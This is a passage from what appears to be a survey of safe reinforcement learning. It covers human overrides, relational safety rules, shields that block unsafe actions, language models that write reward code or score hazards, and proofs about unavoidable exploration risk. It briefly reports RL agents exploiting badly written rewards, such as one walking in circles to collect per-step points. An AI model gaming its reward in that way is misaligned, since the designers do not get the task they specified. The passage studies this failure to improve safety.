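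Much of the improvement came from knowledge that people had put into the helpers, and less came from learning when to intervene. The robot never succeeded at the ring or towel task without CodePolicy, and it succeeded about half the time without trajectory correction. When Lin and colleagues kept both helpers but replaced the scheduler's choices with random ones in fixed proportions, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on the towel task.

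People still had to supply the demonstrations and the ready-made moves. They also had to override the robot when it was about to do something unsafe, mostly early in training. The scheduler can't replace these overrides, because its reward includes no separate penalty for danger and it learns from what has already happened. In the ring task, a person controlled the arm for only about 24 seconds of a 131-minute training run, but someone had to be watching to know when to take over.

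## Relational knowledge and logical rules

Relational knowledge consists of facts and rules that refer to objects and the relations between them instead of to particular states. Such a rule can cover every situation of the same kind, while a teacher who takes over from a robot corrects one action in one situation.

Suppose a robot clears tables in a café. It might describe part of the scene as

cup(c1), table(t1), at_edge(c1, t1)

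which means that c1 is a cup, t1 is a table, and the cup stands at the table's edge. A rule about pushing cups could then read

push(X), if cup(X), table(T) and at_edge(X, T) → broken(X) with probability 0.3; no change with probability 0.7

The variables X and T stand for any cup and any table. With 20 cups and 5 tables, there are 100 combinations. An agent that estimated each one separately would have to break cups in many of them before it learned to avoid all 100. An agent that starts with the rule need not break any, and one that learns the rule from experience may need to break only a few.

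### Guiding a relational learner to rare rewards

Driessens and Džeroski (2004), in *Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning*, combined such descriptions with Q-learning. Their main test was the blocks world, where an agent moves blocks between stacks and the floor. Ten blocks can form nearly 59 million states, too many for a practical table of estimates.

After each episode, their agent turns every step into an example consisting of the state, the action and the Q-learning target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). A relational regression algorithm then learns to predict the target from facts such as whether one block is above another. They compared two such algorithms. One grows a decision tree of tests on these relations, and the other stores examples and averages the targets of those most similar to the current case.

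Relational representations help an agent generalise from a reward but not find the first one. If the task is to put all ten blocks on the floor, only one of 59 million states is the goal. Even when the agent is one move from the goal, it has 73 moves to choose from.

Driessens and Džeroski let a "reasonable" policy choose the actions in some episodes. The policy could come from a person, a hand-written program or earlier learning, and it did not have to be optimal. The agent learned from these guided episodes in the same way as from its own. Driessens and Džeroski tried giving all the guidance at the start, spreading it through training, and giving it on request from starting positions where the agent had failed.

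| Task | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking all the blocks | Optimal program | The tree learner came close to optimal by itself, but guidance made it faster |
| Putting all the blocks on the floor | Optimal program | No useful learning without guidance; the example-based learner came close to optimal with little guidance |
| Putting one given block on another | Optimal program | Guidance on request cut the tree learner's failures from 11% to 3.9% |
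| Tetris | Program that cleared 6.3 lines per game | The agent cleared more than 12 lines |
| Digger, a game of tunnels and monsters | Policy from earlier relational learning | Higher reward, but no faster learning |

The Tetris agent did better than its guide but about ten times worse than other published methods.

The tree learner did badly when all its guidance was perfect and came at the start. In the stacking task, it made no progress during 100 perfect episodes, because they contained no bad moves and it could not learn to tell good moves from bad ones. A guide that alternated optimal moves with random ones worked better. With 500 such episodes and some further exploration, the tree learner found the optimal policy for putting all the blocks on the floor.

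Driessens and Džeroski were trying to find rare rewards, not to avoid hazards. García and Fernández later classed the method as useful for safety because it uses outside knowledge to change how the agent explores. A guided agent probably makes fewer dangerous moves early on, but these experiments don't measure that. Nothing can break in the blocks world, and the Digger results cover reward rather than deaths.

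### Tracing a dead end back to an action

Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, in *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*, studied robots that learn relational rules from their own experience. Their robot starts without knowing any actions. It tries unfamiliar actions until it has enough experience of them, then uses the rules it has learned to plan. If it finds no plan, it asks a teacher to demonstrate the next action.

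One successful example can save a robot many trials. Suppose that opening a box depends on six facts, each of which may have to be true or false. A robot working alone may need 64 trials to find a combination that works. Once a teacher has shown it one, it can find out which facts matter in six trials by changing one fact at a time. Demonstrations and an analysis of the rules reduced exploration by up to 60% in some test domains and improved the success rate by 35% in others.

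The robot is more likely to miss a hazard when it explores less. In later tests, it treated an action as familiar after two experiences covered by the same rule. Two trials would both pass without an accident 42% of the time if the action had a 35% chance of causing one, and 98% of the time if the chance were 1%.

Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, in *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning*, therefore added a way to learn from dead ends, which are situations from which the robot can no longer complete its task. It works as follows:

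1. The robot finds no plan and asks for help. The teacher confirms that nothing can be done.
2. A planner looks for the smallest change to the state that would make the task possible again, such as the cup being whole. Martínez and colleagues call this change an excuse.
3. The robot marks as dangerous every rule whose effects include a fact in the excuse. The rule about pushing cups qualifies because it can produce broken(X).
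4. Before the robot uses a dangerous rule again, it simulates each possible effect and tries to plan from there. It then adds up the probabilities of the effects that leave it without a plan. For a cup that the task requires, the sum is 0.3.
5. If the sum exceeds an accepted level, which starts at zero, the robot consults the teacher, who either approves the action or demonstrates a safer one. Approval raises the accepted level for that rule.

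The new method was tested on a simulated car that had a 35% chance of a flat tyre on each move. Only the long roads had spare tyres along the way. A learner that had never had a flat tyre near a spare had not learned to change one, so it kept taking the short road. After 15 episodes, the car succeeded 98% of the time with the new method and 88% without it. The new method needed about one extra demonstration.

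In the other test, a robot had to assemble an industrial part. From the eleventh episode on, one peg lay on its side and could roll out of reach if the robot gripped it badly. The teacher could show the robot how to stand the peg up first. Over 500 simulated runs, the success rate rose above 90% with an average of 0.9 extra demonstrations. Martínez and colleagues also used the method on a real robot but did not run enough trials to report success rates.

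The robot has to reach a dead end before it can mark any rule as dangerous. Ng and Petrick's *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* likewise uses dead ends the agent has already reached to keep it out of them in later episodes. *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning* (2015) also keeps dangerous effects out of robots' plans to stop them repeating unrecoverable errors, such as breaking an object. Because relational rules apply across similar objects, a robot that breaks one cup can learn to avoid breaking others.

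### Shields that block actions

A designer who knows a safety rule in advance can prevent even the first accident. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues described how to turn such a rule and a simplified model of the environment into a shield, which blocks unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

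Forbidding only the final step into a hazard may be too late, so the construction works backwards from the hazard. Suppose a strip of wet floor beside a stairwell is so slippery that any move on it may end in a fall down the stairs. The first pass rules out every action that can lead directly into the stairwell, which leaves no allowed action on the wet strip. The next pass treats the strip as unsafe too and rules out every step onto it. The process repeats until a pass rules out nothing new.

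Such a shield stops the stairwell robot from taking the last step of the short route, as a watching teacher would. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that these shields give formal guarantees as long as both the model and the rule are accurate.

The agent also has to learn that the blocked actions are unavailable. Suppose the stairwell robot has learned from old recordings that the last step of the short route is worth 19. If its updates still use that figure, it will keep walking to the edge, where the shield stops it. From there, going back 3 steps and taking the long route is worth 12 − 3 = 9. If the updates include only allowed actions, the edge gets this lower value, and the robot learns to take the long route from the start.

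Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, use this kind of update. They assume the designer supplies a test g(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 otherwise. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest allowed one. They prove that Q-learning restricted in this way still converges.

In the Atari game Bank Heist, their agent scored 1,346 points, against 613 when the system only replaced forbidden actions without changing the updates, and 473 with no guard. In Seaquest, the median time to the first safety violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. A perfect test applied at every step would prevent all violations, so the Seaquest figure reflects either gaps in the test or the agent's behaviour without it.

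### Weighing actions by how safe they are

A shield that forbids any risk of an accident can leave an agent with no permitted action. If the long route also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall, the stairwell robot could not cross at all. Such a shield also needs definite facts, but a camera may only indicate that an obstacle is probably ahead.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, attach probabilities to both facts and rules. A small logic program calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

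π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) π(a′ | s)

The sum runs over all available actions a′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In their driving example, the sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The unshielded policy accelerates half the time. If all its other actions are completely safe, the shielded policy accelerates with probability

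0.28 × 0.5 / (0.28 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22

The chance of a crash on this step falls from 36% to about 16%. But if the agent had learned to accelerate 99% of the time, the shielded policy would still accelerate 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective, −α log P(safe | s), that penalises policies with a low overall probability of being safe. The coefficient α sets the term's weight.

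They compared this method with PPO and with a conventional shield that rejects actions outright, on two grid games and a car-racing game. Their sensors were more than 99% accurate, but the conventional shield had to round each reading to yes or no, so it treated a 40% chance of fire as no fire. With these noisy sensors, the new method had 51% fewer violations than PPO and 24.5% fewer than the conventional shield. It also earned slightly more reward than either.

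Looking further ahead made the agent safer, but computation time grew quickly. In a version of Pac-Man, a shield that considered three steps instead of one reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. Evaluating the rules took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

Ascari and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the safety of whole behaviours, such as driving to the next junction. As the car drives, the method updates its estimate of the chance that the rest of the behaviour will be safe. If three steps remain and each has a 90% chance of being safe, the estimate settles at 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

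The test used a simulated town where the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last action, so braking close to a pedestrian could fail. The new shield had 75% fewer violations than one that checked a single step, and 98% fewer when the safety estimates were trained beforehand. That training requires driving experience, which could itself be dangerous to collect on a real street.

### Learning the model that a shield needs

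A designer may know what can happen after an action but not how likely each result is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates these probabilities while the agent learns. It counts how often each result occurs and calculates a range for its probability. The range narrows as data accumulate.

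Suppose an action has between a 10% and a 30% chance of leading to a hazard, and the designer accepts up to 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The standard shield is cautious. It allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the rest of a 100-step period with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

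The first shield is built without data, so almost every action looks unsafe and it mostly relies on that exception. Brorholt and colleagues updated the shield every 1,000 episodes. In four of their five test environments, one or two updates were enough for the 95% rule to apply most of the time. In the fifth, a simulated aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude unpredictably. The shield kept relying on the exception, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

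A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explored, which was on 5% of steps. When they confined exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the environments. Their approach means accepting some unsafe moves during training.

The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In one environment, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let it take the more rewarding road, where 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. A shield with a 100-step horizon made it take the safe road.

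### Missing rules and misread objects

A rule about cups does not protect a glass bottle unless someone has listed bottles as breakable. Missing knowledge can also make a shield worse than having no shield. In Yang and colleagues' racing game, the rules covered the grass beside the track but not the car's inertia. With a conventional shield, the agent committed 18% more violations than PPO without one, even though the shield's sensors were perfect. They explained that an agent with incomplete safety information has to act a little unsafely to learn.

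Rules that a robot learns for itself can also be wrong. Martínez and colleagues noted that several sets of rules may explain a small amount of experience about equally well. If the only two cups a robot has broken were both red and both at the edge of a table, a rule about red cups fits as well as a rule about edges. A robot that learns the rule about red cups might avoid all of them but still push a blue cup off the table.

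A correct rule still fails if the robot misreads the scene. The real robot in Martínez and colleagues' experiments needed objects that were easy to tell apart and at least two cameras, to keep track of an object when something blocked one view. Even if a robot has four sensors that are each right 99% of the time and err independently, at least one is wrong on about 4% of steps.

Delayed observations cause similar errors, because a shield may approve an action for a position that the robot has already left. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends conventional shields to handle these delays and tests shields in driving simulators.

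### The same rule as a penalty or a block

A designer can also use a safety rule to penalize actions without blocking them. If the rule marks the last step of the short route as unsafe, the stairwell robot can lose points every time it takes that step, whether or not it falls. Any penalty above 3.80 then makes the long route better.

Yang and colleagues compared the two uses of the same rules by training some agents with only the reweighting and others with only the penalty in the training objective. Reweighting alone led to fewer violations in the two grid games, but the penalty alone did better in the racing game, where the rules did not account for inertia. With perfect sensors, combining the two gave 10.8% fewer violations than reweighting alone and 24.7% fewer than the penalty alone.

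In other experiments, blocking or reweighting has been much safer than relying on the reward. On Ascari and colleagues' town map with unreliable braking, their shield led to 79% fewer violations than a shaped reward when it learned its safety estimates during training, and 99% fewer when it learned them beforehand. Brorholt and colleagues penalised violations in all their experiments, so they could test what a shield adds to a penalty. One of the two environments below is the choice between two roads. In the other, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in.

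| Environment | Penalty alone | Penalty and adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads | Reward 9.57, unsafe in 40.1% of episodes | Reward 5.12, unsafe in 0.0% |
| Gravity well | Reward 30.35, unsafe in 99.2% of episodes | Reward 8.27, unsafe in 3.9% |

The agents given only a penalty earned more because the rewards of the risky behaviour outweighed the penalty. A larger penalty might have changed this.

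A mistake in the rules also affects the two uses differently. Suppose the stairwell robot's map correctly marks the last step of the short route as unsafe but wrongly marks one step of the long route. If the rule blocks both steps, the robot cannot cross, and someone will probably notice the error. If the rule instead subtracts 5 points for each marked step, the short route is worth 10.80 and the long route 7, so the robot goes back to walking past the stairwell.

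## Language models as a source of rewards and hazard knowledge

The rules and penalties that protected the stairwell robot all came from a person who knew about the hazard. A language model can supply some of this knowledge instead, because its training text includes many descriptions of falls, fires and collisions. It can write the code that calculates a reward, turn a warning in ordinary language into a cost, or judge whether an action looks dangerous. But a designer or the robot's sensors must still provide the location of the stairs in a particular building.

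### From written rules to reward code

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang and Hu, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent must earn reward while obeying a safety rule written in free-form text. One network translated the text into a map of forbidden states, and another used the map to choose actions. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing methods and cut violations by a factor of 1.8.

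The translating network had to learn what the rules meant from the environment's record of violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removed that requirement by using language models to predict violations. The predictor sometimes classified risky but safe actions as violations, which made the agent more cautious than necessary. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) extended the approach to rules about whole sequences of actions. Its agents still broke the rules, but less often than agents with a standard cost function.

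*Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots and improve it using the training results. It evaluated the rewards on task performance, not safety. They matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another.

A robot can raise its score in simulation by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for high scores tends to discard safety terms from the reward. Because *DrEureka* (2024) aimed for policies that would work on real robots, it asked the language model to include safety terms from the start. A safety term added afterwards may be so large that it makes the robot overcautious.

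### Reward code that made agents worse

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward code in small grid worlds. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a description of the task and of the data available to the reward function. It wrote a Python function that adjusted the task's own reward, and a PPO agent trained on the modified reward. In one task, LavaGap, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The other two tasks below involve keys and locked doors.

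| Task | Success without shaping | Model's first attempt | After revisions | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |

The model's first attempt helped where the agent rarely succeeded by itself, but it hurt performance in LavaGap. An agent that already reaches the goal in most episodes probably has little to gain from extra rewards and can still be misled by them. LavaGap results varied widely between runs, so the 10-point gap that remained after revisions may be due to chance. The success rate does not distinguish dying in the lava from running out of time.

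Some of the code was easy to exploit. One DoorKey function gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so it walked in circles, as the bicycle agent had, and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. In other cases the model got details of the interface wrong, such as which number stood for which action. A penalty for walking into lava might then punish a turn instead.

Wang and colleagues ran each new reward function in a sandbox, a restricted environment where faulty code can do no damage, and asked the language model for a new version if it failed. This test catches code that crashes but not code that rewards an agent for walking in circles, so they also trained an agent for 500 trial episodes. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of the episodes succeeded, the model received a warning and revised its code.

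These warnings were sometimes wrong. In a small test on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers turned this warning off, which suggests it had prompted changes to rewards that were already working. Much of the benefit of revision may also come from better instructions. When the first prompt fully described the interface and listed common mistakes, revision had no statistically clear advantage with any of three models, including the more capable Claude Opus 5.

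The trial run is easy to do in a simulator, but on a real robot it would mean running 500 episodes under an untested reward.

### Turning a warning into a cost

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, avoid trial runs by training entirely on recorded data. Their method, PROCO, is for recordings that contain few accidents or none. Such recordings can mislead an agent. If an operator always stops a robot just before a collision, the last recorded states look safe, even though the robot could not have stopped by itself. PROCO works as follows:

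1. The language model receives the meaning of each state variable, the safety rule in words and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. It writes a function that labels states as safe or unsafe. For the stairwell robot, it might label everything within half a metre of the edge as unsafe.
2. The system tests the function on up to 100 recorded unsafe examples, all of which it must label correctly. It also has to label an acceptable share of the safe recordings as unsafe, neither too many nor too few. If it fails, the model gets feedback and tries again.
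3. The system learns a model of the environment and simulates what could happen after the recorded states. The function labels the results, which provides examples of danger that no robot had to experience.
4. An existing learning method uses these examples to work out which states lead to unavoidable violations, and trains a policy to stay out of them.

The researchers combined PROCO with three such methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, after removing every unsafe example from the training data. They counted a cost score of up to 1 as safe, although only a score of 0 would mean no violations.

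| Learning method | Average cost, without and with PROCO | Average reward, without and with PROCO | Tasks with a safe score, without and with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |

The reduction in cost is large, but FISOR also lost nearly three quarters of its reward. On one task with a simulated car, its cost fell from 14.56 to 0.52 while its reward fell from 0.80 to 0.03, so the car barely performed the task. The comparison also favours PROCO, because the original methods had no examples of danger to learn from. When Xue and colleagues restored all the unsafe data, adding PROCO to FISOR still improved safety but lowered reward.

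Agents became less safe when the researchers left out the tests in step 2 or the instruction to be strict. However, a function that misses 2% of hazards still has about a 13% chance of passing a test on 100 representative examples, and no test can reveal a kind of hazard that is missing from the examples. If every attempt fails, PROCO uses the best of the rejected functions.

### Scoring each action

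A language model can also judge actions one at a time. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in a highway simulator with two small models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B. After each action during training, the model received the car's speed and time to collision in its current lane, before and after the action. The prompt specified a score from 0 to 10, with priority on avoiding collisions and a target speed of about 30 metres per second when safe.

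In one version, the agent's reward was the average of this score and the simulator's own reward, which favours speed and penalises crashes. The table gives results after 50,000 training steps.

| Road | No language model | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 89% without a crash, 26.8 m/s | 99%, 22.6 m/s | 57%, 27.8 m/s |
| Merging traffic | 73% without a crash, 27.4 m/s | 98%, 23.4 m/s | 54%, 27.9 m/s |

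With the same prompt, one model made the car safer and slower, and the other made it crash about four times as often on the highway. Averaging the model's score with the simulator's reward also halved the simulator's crash penalty, so the agent relied more on the model's score. When the researchers instead added Qwen's score to the full simulator reward, the car avoided crashes in 91% of highway episodes but drove at only 23.2 metres per second.

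The prompt left out the neighbouring lanes, so a lane change that cut off a faster car could still score well. The simulator also made slow driving look better than it was, because the other cars pulled ahead and left an empty road. Anvar and colleagues used a single random seed for the baseline, so chance may account for part of the differences. Larger models might judge better, but they would still need the relevant information.

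If a crash ends the episode, adding any positive reward to every step gives the agent more to lose by crashing, so some of the benefit may not depend on the model's judgement.

### Whether the score responds to the hazard

A vision-language model can judge a camera image directly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a caption. They wrote one set of captions for safe driving and another for dangerous driving, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The agent received a small bonus when the image matched the safe captions. They scaled this bonus by a confidence weight based on the gap between the image's similarity to the safe captions and its similarity to the dangerous ones.

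The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the self-adjusting penalty from constrained learning. Both versions trained in the MetaDrive simulator. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its safety cost exceeded four times the limit.

| Setting | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | Task return without CLIP | Task return with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | −307 | −845 |
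| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −794 | −543 |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −653 | −468 |

CLIP made the car safer only in the hard setting, which had the densest traffic and the largest map. Part of that gain may have come from driving less, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no safety cost but very little return, compared with 5.2% without it. The gain was only 12.2 percentage points, and two sets of training runs with the same configuration differed by 8.2 points in that setting.

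A few months earlier, in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming had reported the opposite pattern, with a gain in the medium setting and none in the hard one. They had also claimed that CLIP detects danger before a collision, but in their later tests on a simulated racetrack, similarity to the danger captions did not rise before contact.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, then tested what the confidence weight was measuring by applying it to racing episodes by agents that had never received it. The weight fell about 20 steps before contact, but it fell most when hazards were far away. Negating the safe captions made almost no difference, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. The weight seemed to measure how closely the image resembled a racing car on a track. A car drifting off course looks less like that, whether or not a barrier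 is ahead.

They also trained new agents in the hard MetaDrive setting with different confidence weights:

| Confidence weight | Catastrophes |
|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 28.1% |
| Calculated from the current image | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 17.6% |
| Copied from a different episode | 21.0% |

A fixed weight did about as well as the one computed with CLIP, so the improvement is not evidence that the weight responded to hazards. The experiment was too small to show that the two are equally good. Comparing CLIP only with a learner that uses no language model is not enough, because a reader who saw only the first two rows could have concluded that CLIP was recognising danger. With a larger version of CLIP, similarity to the danger captions did rise before contact on the racetrack, but whether the hazards caused the rise has not been tested.

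### Queries too slow for control

Large vision-language models can describe a scene in more detail than CLIP, but they are slower. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, put the time for one query at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels between 7 and 28 metres during one query.

Huang and colleagues therefore use the large model only to calculate rewards during training, and the finished policy drives without it. A fast object detector first looks for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds any, the large model describes the risk from several recent images, and the system converts the description into a reward. Meanwhile, the agent keeps driving in the simulator, and the system adds the rewards later.

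In the CARLA driving simulator, the average collision severity was 1.75 kilometres per hour, compared with 10.09 for the strongest earlier method based on a vision-language model. Severity here means how hard the car hits things, not how often. The detector also limits which hazards the large model can examine. Its list of objects includes giraffes but not fallen trees. For anything not on the list, the system relies on comparing an overhead image with two fixed captions, much like the scores Tetteh and Fleming examined.

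Other systems save time by querying the language model less often. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that sorts driving data by physical measures, such as time to collision, and queries GPT-4 only about ambiguous cases. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the system stores the model's list of useful actions for each goal and reuses it whenever that goal recurs. The agent is still allowed to try unlisted actions occasionally, in case the model was wrong. This is sensible for actions that merely look useless, but if the list were meant to keep a robot out of a stairwell, the robot would sometimes enter it anyway and could fall.

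In *SARAD* (2026), a language model chooses the driving actions. Before the car carries out each action, a second, smaller language model with 0.6 billion parameters estimates the probability that it will cause a collision. If the estimate is above a threshold, predefined safety rules take over. The smaller model learned from simulated driving, so, like the Blocker in Road Runner, it may miss kinds of crash that were rare or absent in its training data.

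## Why some authors argue that complete avoidance needs outside knowledge

A danger predictor may miss a kind of crash it has no examples of. An agent that learns only from its own trials starts with no examples of any hazard. García and Fernández concluded that such an agent cannot completely avoid hazards in a high-risk environment, because it has to enter a hazardous state before it can label that state as hazardous.

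### The argument from untried actions

Suppose two buildings look identical to a robot's sensors and differ only in what lies behind one doorway. In the first building it is a shortcut. In the second it is a stairwell that destroys any robot that falls in. The argument then has four steps:

1. Until the robot goes through the doorway, it observes exactly the same things in both buildings.
2. A robot that learns only from its own trials has nothing else to base its choices on, so it is equally likely to try the doorway in either building. Call the probability that it ever does so q.
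3. In the second building, the robot is destroyed with probability q. In the first, it never finds the shortcut with probability 1 − q.
4. These two probabilities add up to 1, so no learning method can make both of them small.

A robot with q = 0 is safe from the stairwell but gives up every shortcut of this kind. It also needs to have something safe to do already. A parked robot can stay where it is, but a helicopter in mid-air has no such choice, and its first action is as untried as any other. The conclusion therefore applies to agents that have to improve by trying new things, since an agent that can safely stand still forever will avoid every hazard but learn nothing.

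Knowledge supplied only at the start has the same problem. García and Fernández judged that "this initialization alone is not sufficient to prevent the undesirable situations" that come up in later exploration. A recording of a safe route, for example, contains no information about the doorway.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues were more cautious in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018), where they said it might be infeasible "to prevent all catastrophes without requiring extensive prior knowledge". They cited García and Fernández's survey for this, so they endorsed the argument but added no separate evidence for it.

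### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a version of the argument for agents that run forever. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The best possible reward is the most the agent could expect to earn from wherever it has ended up, so a robot at the bottom of a stairwell counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would earn more.

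The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment. A policy's value is a weighted average of future rewards, each between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1 and could approach 1 only if almost all rewards from then on were nearly perfect. An agent that had found such a heaven could stop exploring, because it would have nothing better to look for.

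The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as going through the doorway, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as standing in front of it. Suppose the agent tries the behaviour there only 50 times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the 51st attempt brings perfect rewards forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the 51st attempt in the second environment either. There it keeps falling short of the best possible value, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
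3. The same reasoning works for any finite number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to try the behaviour infinitely often.
4. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.004% after 1,000 attempts.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. The theorem is therefore that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The word is sometimes too strong, since a robot kept from the stairs by a locked gate may work perfectly well. They accept that it does not suit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before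 it could no longer destroy itself. The gate also depends on outside knowledge, because whoever installed it had to know about the stairs.

The theorem covers only agents that must succeed in every computable environment, including absurd ones where the 51st fall leads to paradise. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried. He survived, but he was not asymptotically optimal, because he could never settle the question without jumping.

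An agent with suitable prior beliefs can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action always earns 0.5. Another earns nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the very start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and still earns nothing, its estimated probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It can stop because of a belief it held before its first trial, and a poor belief could make it stop too late.

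### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves its exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to the possible environments and to the mentor's possible policies, and updates them as it learns. It estimates how much those probabilities would change if the mentor took over for a while. The larger this expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current probabilities.

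They proved that Mentee's probability of handing over control goes to zero, because its initial uncertainty is finite and it eventually has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor. They also proved that its long-run performance at least matches the mentor's. By then, it correctly predicts the rewards of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would detect if its own were worse.

Neither result guarantees that Mentee survives. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues warned that poor generalisation could still lead it to destroy itself while taking the actions it estimates are best. The performance guarantee also compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current position, so it still holds after Mentee has fallen down the stairs, because the mentor could do no better from there.

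One experiment placed Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on, while reward dispensers gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random among the other squares. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It relied on the mentor for the locations of the traps, but its own planning made better use of the safe squares.

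Cohen and colleagues preferred blocking dangerous actions, as in *Trial without Error*, wherever the overseer can recognise them as they come up, because blocking interferes less with the agent. But an overseer may not recognise that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions is dangerous. A mentor who chooses the actions may avoid that sequence because they would never think of it.

### How often the agent has to ask

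Mentee asks less and less often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examined when an agent can ask less often without a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. They started from the same difficulty, that "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster".

In their model, the payoff for a step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. Payoffs of 0.99 on each of 100 steps add up to 99 out of a possible 100, but their product is only about 0.37. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

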